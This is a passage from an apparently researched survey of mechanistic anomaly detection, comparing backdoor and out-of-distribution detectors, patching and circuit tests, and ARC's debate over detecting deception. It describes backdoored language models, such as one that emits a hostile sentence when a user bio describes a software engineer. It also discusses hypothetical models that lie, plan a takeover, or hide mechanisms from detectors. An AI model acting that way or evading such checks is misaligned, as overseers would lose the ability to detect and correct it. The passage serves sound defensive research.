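With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version of the detector averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, the best of seven earlier defences. An offline version of the detector, which sees all the test images at once and can use correlations among them, averaged 0.972. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, the best averages fell to 0.63 for the detector and 0.59 for the earlier defences. Weaker backdoors may explain part of that fall, since the rating can't rise far above 0.5 if an attack rarely succeeds.

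The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest DER on each test, which requires knowing which images are backdoored. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison is fair, but a real user would probably get a lower DER with either method.

These tests come close to the design that Christiano proposed. Backdoored images and clean images of the target class all receive the same label, so the detector can't tell them apart by the label alone. But the trigger also makes each backdoored image look unusual, and the tests include no harmless images with equally unusual patterns.

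To see how errors in the trusted set affect the detector, the researchers took a model with one backdoor and added images carrying a different attack's trigger to its trusted set. The model had not been trained to respond to that trigger, so the images looked unfamiliar but were presumably harmless. Adding them left the AUROC almost unchanged. Scoring them as test inputs instead would have shown whether the detector flags strange patterns that don't activate a backdoor.

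### A backdoor that depends on the user's job

The language-model tests mostly used the small Gemma 2 2B model. The most interesting backdoor has no unusual trigger phrase. Each prompt contains a short biography of the user and a request, and the model answers normally unless the biography describes a software engineer. In that case, it replies with a fixed hostile sentence. The results were:

| Detector | AUROC |
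|---|---|
| Correlation of losses | 0.982 |
| TED, which compares an input's neighbours across layers | 0.761 |
| Mahalanobis distance with normalised activations | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 |
| Dense autoencoder | 0.454 |

A biography of a software engineer is ordinary text, and the Mahalanobis distance scored near chance on these prompts, which suggests that the model's activations on them were not especially unusual. The result is therefore good evidence that the new detector responds to something other than unfamiliar input. The detector also reached an AUROC of 1.000 on a model whose backdoor had been disguised from activation-based detectors, the best of which reached 0.910.

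However, the detector may have responded to the output instead of the mechanism. It measures the loss on the model's own reply, and every triggered reply is the same short, hostile sentence, while the trusted replies are ordinary helpful answers. Losses on such different texts might correlate weakly even if the same mechanism produced them. To check this, the experimenters could ask the model to write the hostile sentence in an innocent context, such as a line of dialogue, and see whether the detector flags that too. They could also train a backdoor whose replies are as varied as the trusted ones.

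The table has no SAE-based detector. The dense autoencoder is a different kind of network, so its poor result doesn't show how a count of unseen features would have performed. In the experiments by Johnston and colleagues, that count succeeded and failed in much the same settings as the Mahalanobis distance. This suggests that it might perform poorly here too, but nobody has tested it.

### Unfamiliar images and what counts as success

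Keenan and colleagues also gave a backdoored classifier four kinds of image: clean photographs, photographs with the trigger, photographs of house numbers, and adversarial examples, which are photographs with tiny changes calculated to cause a particular error. The house numbers were out of distribution because the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles.

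The researchers used a program called UMAP to draw a map on which inputs with correlated losses appear close together. The images grouped mainly by class. Within the classes, the adversarial images formed their own clusters, and in the backdoor's target class the triggered images separated from the clean ones. The house numbers formed clusters far from everything else. UMAP mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so the separation between clusters is more informative than the exact distances.

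The map gives more information than a single anomaly score. In the two-direction example, the backdoored and unfamiliar inputs correlate almost perfectly with each other because there is only one flat direction. A real network has many flat directions, so two inputs can both have low correlations with the trusted set and still be unrelated to each other. If a reviewer has identified one suspicious image as a house number, the map can show that another belongs with it and not with the images that contain the backdoor trigger.

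On a standard out-of-distribution benchmark, the detector was competitive but not consistently better than simpler methods. For this test, the researchers measured changes in the classifier's whole output distribution instead of the loss on one label. These are the AUROCs for their offline version and for a method that measures the distance to the nearest trusted activations:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Offline detector | Nearest neighbours |
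|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar to the training data | 0.852 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.939 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar to the training data | 0.769 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.862 | 0.824 |

Whether these flags are successes depends on the detector's purpose. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the usual goal as rejecting inputs whose meaning differs from that of the training data, because the model shouldn't make a prediction for them. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for an image of a house number, so rejecting the image prevents an error.

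A familiar object with a changed appearance is a different case. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should reject wrong predictions, not unfamiliar inputs. At one level of added brightness, its example classifier still labeled about 80% of the images correctly, so flagging every image would produce mostly false alarms.

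Detecting a mechanistic anomaly is different from detecting unfamiliar content or a backdoor. Like the network that calls an okapi a zebra, a classifier that labels a house number as a ship may be using its normal mechanism. The low correlation could result from an unusual mechanism or from low confidence, which the researchers expect to be common on such images. Comparing house numbers with clean photographs on which the classifier is equally uncertain would help to separate the two explanations. A monitor of unfamiliar content is right to flag a house number, while a backdoor detector that does so has raised a false alarm. Without the comparison, it is unclear whether a detector of unusual mechanisms should flag it.

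### Alice and Bob again

In the quirky arithmetic models, both characters answer only "True" or "False", which avoids the problem of the fixed hostile reply. With a trusted set of Alice's questions, the offline detector separated Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.0. The map of correct responses grouped them first by answer and then by character.

But this test used the original two names, so the detector may have responded to those, and the test didn't include the change from easy to hard questions. Even with varied names and harder questions, the Mahalanobis distance and the count of unseen features were both perfect on addition, so a perfect score here isn't evidence that comparing losses has any advantage over them. Sentiment would be a better test, because both of those detectors were near chance there on a model that had learned the quirk.

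### Costs and the trusted set

The detector has to run the model on every input at every sampled set of weights. On one H100 graphics processor, this took Keenan and colleagues about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts would take one processor about 139 days. For one image model, using 250 sampled sets of weights instead of 2,000 cut the time per image from 120 to about 15 milliseconds and lowered performance only slightly.

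They suggest running a faster activation-based detector first and sending only the inputs it flags to the slower one. This works if the faster detector flags most anomalies. For the software-engineer backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance, so a detector using it would have to flag most harmless prompts to avoid missing many backdoored ones.

The trusted set can be small. On one image model, 50 trusted images were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.988. But the user must trust the mechanism behind each answer as well as the answer, and the mechanism is harder to check. When the researchers replaced 5% of the trusted images with images containing the backdoor's trigger, the AUROC of the class-based score fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

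The user also has to choose a threshold without examples of the anomaly. One suggestion is to accept a fixed rate of false alarms, such as 5%, on trusted data. If the model's everyday inputs include languages or subjects that the trusted set lacks, the actual rate could be much higher.

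## Evidence that separates an unfamiliar input from a different mechanism

A low correlation of losses or a high count of unseen features can come from either an unfamiliar input or a different mechanism. Telling these causes apart requires further evidence, and experiments so far vary in how much they provide.

### The cases side by side

Scores in the table are AUROCs unless it states otherwise.

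| Case | Unfamiliar input? | Different mechanism? | What the score reported | Causal test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh question (invented) | Yes | No | Highest of three scores | By construction |
| Question with "kindly" (invented) | No | Yes | Lowest of three scores | By construction |
| Antonyms in French and Chinese | Yes, for an English trusted set | Mostly shared | No anomaly score | Yes, feature swaps |
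| Typos in stories | Yes | Unknown | 0.815 to 0.999 | No |
| Successful jailbreaks | Often | Unknown | Extra features predict success for 68% of prompts | Only through fine-tuning |
| Images with new content | Yes | Unknown | 0.924 on average | No |
| Quirky addition | Partly (new names, larger numbers) | Very likely | 1.000 for unseen features | No |
| Quirky sentiment | Partly (new names, harder reviews) | Very likely | 0.454 for unseen features | No |
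| Gaperon triggers | Yes | New cause, partly ordinary later steps | Single features detect the triggers; no anomaly score | Yes, patching, ablation and steering |
| Software-engineer backdoor | No | Very likely | 0.982 for losses, 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance | No |

No row except the invented questions combines an anomaly score based only on trusted data with a direct causal test on the same inputs.

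Four further tests could fill this gap: comparing the suspect input with equally unfamiliar controls, tracing the connections between features, patching in activations from a normal input, and cutting the network down to the parts it needs for trusted inputs.

### Controls as strange as the suspect

A novelty-matched control is a harmless input that is as unfamiliar as the suspect one but is known to be processed normally by the model. If the experimenter matches the inputs on one score, they have to compare them on another. Suppose a flagged text has an energy score of 600. The experimenter collects 99 harmless texts with scores close to 600 and compares all 100 on a second measure, such as the correlation of losses. If the flagged text is merely unfamiliar, it has only a 1% chance of having the lowest correlation of the 100.

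A result that extreme would make it unlikely that the matched kind of unfamiliarity explains the difference, though other kinds still could. For example, a fake Latin trigger matches the strange wording of a real one, but the Gaperon models saw only the real one in training.

The test needs little computing, but it is hard to know whether the model processes the controls normally. For a Welsh control, that is exactly what is in question. Controls are easier to find for a planted backdoor because the experimenter knows which phrases do not trigger it.

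Researchers have used such controls to study backdoors. The Gaperon experiments included fake triggers, scrambled triggers and translation requests, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same prompts through a clean copy of the model. Among tests of anomaly detectors, the nearest equivalent is Johnston and colleagues' use of varied names, which made the Alice-like and Bob-like names in the test equally new.

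### Following the connections between features

The next test compares what activated a feature on the suspect input with what usually activates it. If an earlier feature $i$ adds its direction to the residual stream and a later feature $j$ reads from it, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

$$a_{ij} = f_i\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_i$ is its direction and $w_j$ is the encoder vector of the later feature. An activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5 contribute 1.5. In the worked example, this would show the French-output feature getting its input from the translation request in one case and from "kindly" in the other, although its activation is the same.

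*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a related plan from ARC's research. The researchers would first look for features that causally explain why a model performs well on trusted data, then look for outliers on those features only. One such feature might be the product of three activations. A simpler case from the worked example is $T \cdot N$, the product of "translation request" and "French is the target". It explains nearly all the French output on trusted inputs, but it is 0 for the question with "kindly".

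Tracing connections can therefore show that a familiar feature did not become active for its usual reasons. But it can't show whether the new reason is a trigger or something harmless, such as a question whose correct answer is "Bon appétit". It also requires transcoders or SAEs at many layers, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of their prompts.

EleutherAI has tried anomaly detection with estimates for single components, with mixed results. It also traced connections between components, but only with known pairs of Alice and Bob prompts.

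### Classifying reasoning steps by their attribution graphs

A classifier can learn from labelled examples which graphs are suspicious. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built one to find mistakes in the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They replaced every MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, drew an attribution graph for each reasoning step, and pruned each graph to the parts that carry most of the influence on the output, for example 80%.

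They then summarised each graph as a list of numbers, including how many features are active, how strong they are, which layers they are in and how densely they connect. The list also includes the probability and entropy of the model's next token. A classifier that combines many small decision trees learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

The problems were logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions in words. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong steps:

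| Test problems | Trained on the same kind | Trained on one other kind (best) | Trained on all three | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.652 | 0.588 |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.696 | 0.905 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.570 | 0.706 | 0.626 |

The graph classifier beat all the earlier methods, which used the model's output probabilities or activations, when it was trained and tested on the same kind of problem. It transferred poorly to other kinds. A classifier trained on logic scored 0.444 on GSM8K, which is worse than guessing. Even on the kind of problem it was trained on, a classifier that catches 95% of wrong steps also flags 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K.

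The classifier needs many labelled mistakes, and someone looking for a backdoor has no such examples. A program can label the logic and arithmetic steps. For GSM8K, a larger language model labelled each step, and the researchers reviewed a substantial share of its labels.

Training on correct steps alone might not work either. When Zhao and colleagues projected the graph measurements onto two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. A detector that measures distance from the average correct step could therefore miss many mistakes, unless they stand out in dimensions the projection left out.

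The graph classifier also depended less on the arrangement of the connections than on the strength and influence of the features. Removing all measurements of the arrangement reduced the arithmetic AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the measurements of feature strength and influence reduced it to 0.883. Detecting wrong answers is also different from detecting unusual mechanisms, because a model can make a mistake using its normal method or, like Bob, reach the right answer using a faulty one.

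The researchers also used the graphs to correct two errors. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. The graph showed a very active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. To correct the other error, they strengthened a feature that was too weak. They describe these corrections as a proof of concept, and two chosen cases can't show how often the method would work.

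### A replacement that computes something else

An attribution graph built with transcoders describes what the transcoders compute, and this can differ from what the original model computes. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, constructs a case in which it does. The original layer takes the absolute value of each entry in a vector:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

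A transcoder trained on random vectors learned almost exactly these two features for each entry. Olah then made one vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original layer processes $p$ like any other vector, so this feature represents a memory that the layer doesn't have. The feature develops because training favors sparsity, and one active feature can replace three.

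With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorised feature matches the original layer on $p$ but not on a nearby input. For $p$ itself, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and the output is correct. If the input's first entry falls to 0.9, the original layer's output starts with (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorised feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

This could cause an anomaly detector to raise a false alarm or miss a real anomaly. If the same email footer appears thousands of times in a transcoder's training data, the transcoder might learn a single feature for the whole footer, even if the model processes it word by word. A small change to the footer could then switch that feature off, and the graph would show a new route although the model was working as before. Conversely, the model might have memorised a trigger that the transcoder imitates with ordinary features.

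As a partial remedy, Olah compares *Jacobians*, the matrices that record how each output responds to a small change in each input. For $p$, the original layer's first three outputs each depend only on their own input. With the memorised feature, each of them depends on all three inputs. Adding the squared difference between the two matrices to the training objective,

$$\|J_{MLP} - J_{transcoder}\|_F^2$$

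removed the memorised feature in the toy model. It left some neighbouring features slightly distorted.

Training can get around this penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also suspects that an exact match would be undesirable in real models, because neurons that each take part in several concepts blur the Jacobian. He asks readers to treat all of this as preliminary and low-confidence. The danger is limited because each transcoder has to match the real model's activations one layer at a time, which leaves little room for a completely different algorithm. It is still a good reason to confirm any suspicious connection by intervening on the original model.

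### Patching from a matched normal input

Patching provides that confirmation. It requires a normal input as similar as possible to the flagged one, with its tokens in the same positions, that leads to a different answer. If both inputs lead to the same answer, a patch may leave the answer unchanged even when the mechanisms differ.

Copying an activation from the normal run into the flagged run tests whether the unusual answer depends on the activation it replaces. Copying the flagged run's activation into the normal run tests whether that activation is enough to cause the unusual answer. If neither patch has an effect, that part of the network may not influence the answer, like the attention features that detected the Gaperon triggers without controlling the language. Another pathway could also be masking its effect.

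A full search that tests 1,024 attention heads in both directions on 100 pairs of inputs takes 204,800 runs, though gradients can narrow the list of heads first. The Gaperon studies show that patching can trace a backdoor, but those researchers knew the trigger. An experimenter investigating a flagged input first has to guess which part is suspicious, perhaps by using an attribution graph or changing one phrase at a time.

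### Keeping only the circuit for trusted inputs

The last test works without a guess about the trigger. The experimenter finds a set of components that can reproduce the model's answers on trusted data when every other component is fixed at its average, then runs the flagged input through this reduced network. If the original answer disappears, it depended on something that isn't needed to produce the answers on trusted data.

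*MAD Agenda*, an undated set of research notes, calls the general approach "downgrading" and discusses several problems with it. One is that an explanation can look accurate even if it leaves out both a part of the circuit that promotes an answer and a part that inhibits it, because the two omissions cancel.

Another problem arises when the experimenter grades an explanation by how well the reduced model does its task. The notes repeat an example from Redwood Research in which a model solves logic puzzles. In hard mode, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 20 and abstaining earns 0, so the model always abstains. One false explanation is that the model answers hard puzzles correctly.

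Causal scrubbing tests this claim by swapping each input for one that the explanation treats as equivalent. Half the time, the swap gives a hard puzzle a correct answer that the model produced in easy mode. This raises the average score in hard mode from 0 to 5, so the false explanation appears to account for better performance than the model can achieve. Comparing the reduced network's answers with the original model's would expose the error.

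An input that keeps its answer under this test may still trigger a backdoor, because a backdoor can work through components that the circuit retains. An input can also lose its answer without a backdoor. For example, a circuit found using English data might leave out the components that process Welsh, so any Welsh question would fail. The test therefore needs novelty-matched controls too. Finding the circuit takes a long search, but each flagged input then needs only one more run. None of the detectors in the earlier experiments used this test.

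### One flagged input, test by test

Suppose a company's model approves or rejects expense claims, and its trusted set contains only English claims. A Welsh claim arrives with valid receipts and the reference code "larkspur-77". The model approves the claim, but a count of unseen features flags it. The Welsh text may have caused the flag, or the code may be a trigger that forces approval.

Approval is correct in either case, so the reviewer removes the receipts from a copy of the claim. The controls are other Welsh claims without receipts, each with an equally odd code.

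| Test | Favours an unfamiliar input | Favours a different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matched controls | The model rejects both the copy and the controls. | The model approves the copy but rejects the controls. |
| 2. Attribution | The receipts contribute most to the approval of the original claim, as in English. | The reference code contributes most. |
| 3. Patching | Replacing the code's activations with those from a control barely changes the preference for approval. | The same patch removes most of the preference, and the reverse patch makes the model approve a control. |
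| 4. Trusted circuit | The original claim and valid Welsh claims with other codes all keep their approval, or all lose it. | Only the original claim loses its approval. |

If the model approves both the copy and the controls, it may just read Welsh badly. That fault is worth fixing, but it isn't evidence of a trigger. If the model rejects the copy, the code could still be part of a trigger that requires both the code and the receipts. The second test covers that case by examining the original claim.

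In the third test, the model's logit for "approve" minus its logit for "reject" might be 4.0 on the copy and −3.0 on a control. If the patch reduces the difference on the copy to −2.5, it closes 6.5 points of the 7.0-point gap between the copy and the control, or 93%. Together with a successful reverse patch, this would be strong evidence that the code causes the approval. If the patch reduces the difference only to 3.8, the code probably isn't responsible, unless its signal has already moved to other tokens by that layer. Patching at several layers would check for this.

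### How finely to divide a mechanism

Someone could object that "the same mechanism" has no fixed meaning because it depends on the level of detail. In a coarse description, the model handles the Welsh and English claims the same way, by checking the receipts. A more detailed description includes the neurons that process each language, and these differ. At the finest level, every input produces its own activations, so no two inputs share a mechanism.

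How finely reasons are divided can change which predictions a detector flags. In Christiano's scheme, a prediction that rests on a reason behind 70% of the trusted cases passes, because no adequate explanation can leave that reason out. If someone divides that reason into 700, one for each combination of lighting and camera angle, each accounts for only 0.1% of the cases. An adequate explanation can then leave out any one of them, so a prediction that rests on it fails. If someone instead merges all reasons into "the weights produced this answer", every prediction passes.

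Some divisions seem less arbitrary than others. In the comments on ARC's article about anomaly detection, Christiano gives an example with large matrices that also works with small ones. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad - bc$. It is zero for rows (2, 3) and (0, 0) because both products are zero, and for rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) because 12 − 12 = 0. Replacing the nonzero entries with random numbers separates the two cases, since the first determinant stays at zero and the second almost certainly doesn't.

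Christiano asks whether something similar holds in general. If an explanation appears to involve two separate mechanisms, there may always be either an efficient test that tells them apart or a better explanation that covers both, which would mean they were never separate. Nobody has proved this, and ARC acknowledges that counterexamples are hard to judge without a precise definition of "distinct", because people can redraw the categories to avoid them.

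*MAD Agenda* suggests penalising complicated explanations, which would discourage the division into 700 reasons. But the right penalty size is unknown, and too large a penalty could favour the explanation "the model normally acts normally" over a longer, more accurate one.

To make the test practical, the experimenter can choose the level of description in advance, based on the decision at stake. If the concern is what determines approval, a new set of neurons for reading Welsh doesn't count as a different mechanism, but a reference code that overrides the receipts does. However, this requires the experimenter to decide which differences matter before looking for anomalies.

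### Harmful plans from ordinary reasoning

The problem is harder when a model always reasons in the same way but has a harmful goal. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu of ARC described a model that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training the answer is always no, so the model behaves well, but after deployment it encounters a situation where the answer is yes.

One participant on an AI safety forum argued that a useful detector can't flag a model's behavior just because the situation is new, since people want models to respond sensibly to new situations. But a model may behave well in training and later attempt a takeover for the same reason, that doing so serves its goal. A detector that doesn't flag familiar reasons in new situations might then miss the takeover attempt.

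ARC argues that the two behaviours could use the same parts of the model and still have different mechanisms. On the trusted set, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In the attack, the answers vary with its strategy.

Vikrant Varma objected in the comments that the deceptive reasoning also influences the answers on the trusted set, so the normal explanation would include it. Christiano replied that an explanation can replace the decision with a constant. Let $h$ be 1 if the model decides to be honest and 0 if it decides to lie, $B$ what it believes and $L$ the lie it would tell. Its answer is then

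$$y = hB + (1-h)L$$

On the trusted set, $h$ is always 1, so the shorter explanation $y = B$ accounts for every answer. Suppose the model believes the diamond will be gone ($B = 0$) but reports that it will be safe ($L = 1$). The shorter explanation predicts 0 and the model answers 1, so the detector flags the answer. A longer explanation that includes $h$ would account for the lie, but the detector flags an answer if any adequate explanation of the trusted data fails to predict it.

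This answers the objection if the trusted set is clean and someone can find the shorter explanation. But the same strictness would cause false alarms. If no patient in a medical model's trusted set is allergic to penicillin, an explanation can also treat "not allergic" as a constant. The first allergic patient then gets a different prescription for a reason that appears abnormal. And if the model has lied in more of the trusted cases than the detector's tolerance allows, every adequate explanation must include $h$, and the detector may miss the next lie.

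Another commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that some useful actions have no normal reason. A new cancer drug can't cure patients "for the normal reason" if no drug has cured that cancer before. Christiano replied that the detector should examine a later step. The patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy, but the cause of the recovery can be new. The forum participant who saw the dilemma had a similar idea, which was to flag all abnormal reasons first and then reduce false alarms by comparing the causes closest to the measurement.

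### Doubts about ARC's programme

In the same comments, Ramana Kumar suggested that the network might instead contain circuits that behave like a concept of lasting objects on the trusted set but not elsewhere. An explanation based on those circuits could cover both a safe diamond and a stolen one. Christiano thought this was probably impossible and asked for a concrete example. Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable, because its terms seem to rule out any counterexample in advance. Christiano did say it could fail if researchers are unable to define "explanation" or to find explanations for important behaviour.

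A former ARC researcher doubts that a clear line separates harmful anomalies from harmless new situations, such as a new way of defending the diamond. The researcher expects false alarms even when a robber just brings a different type of drill, though colleagues at ARC thought that only stranger events would cause them.

ARC has considered detecting tampering by deleting part of an AI's plan and checking whether the evidence becomes inconsistent. If the AI plans to falsify two cameras, deleting half of the plan leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other showing none. Deleting half of an honest plan to protect the diamond might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. The idea fails if a robber is also attacking the cameras, because half of the honest plan then protects only one of them.

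*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, says that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well.

He also describes a problem that would affect all tests on a finished model. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism that well, attribution, patching and circuit searches could all fail to find it. ARC proposes to get around this by monitoring training and recording new structures as they form in the weights.
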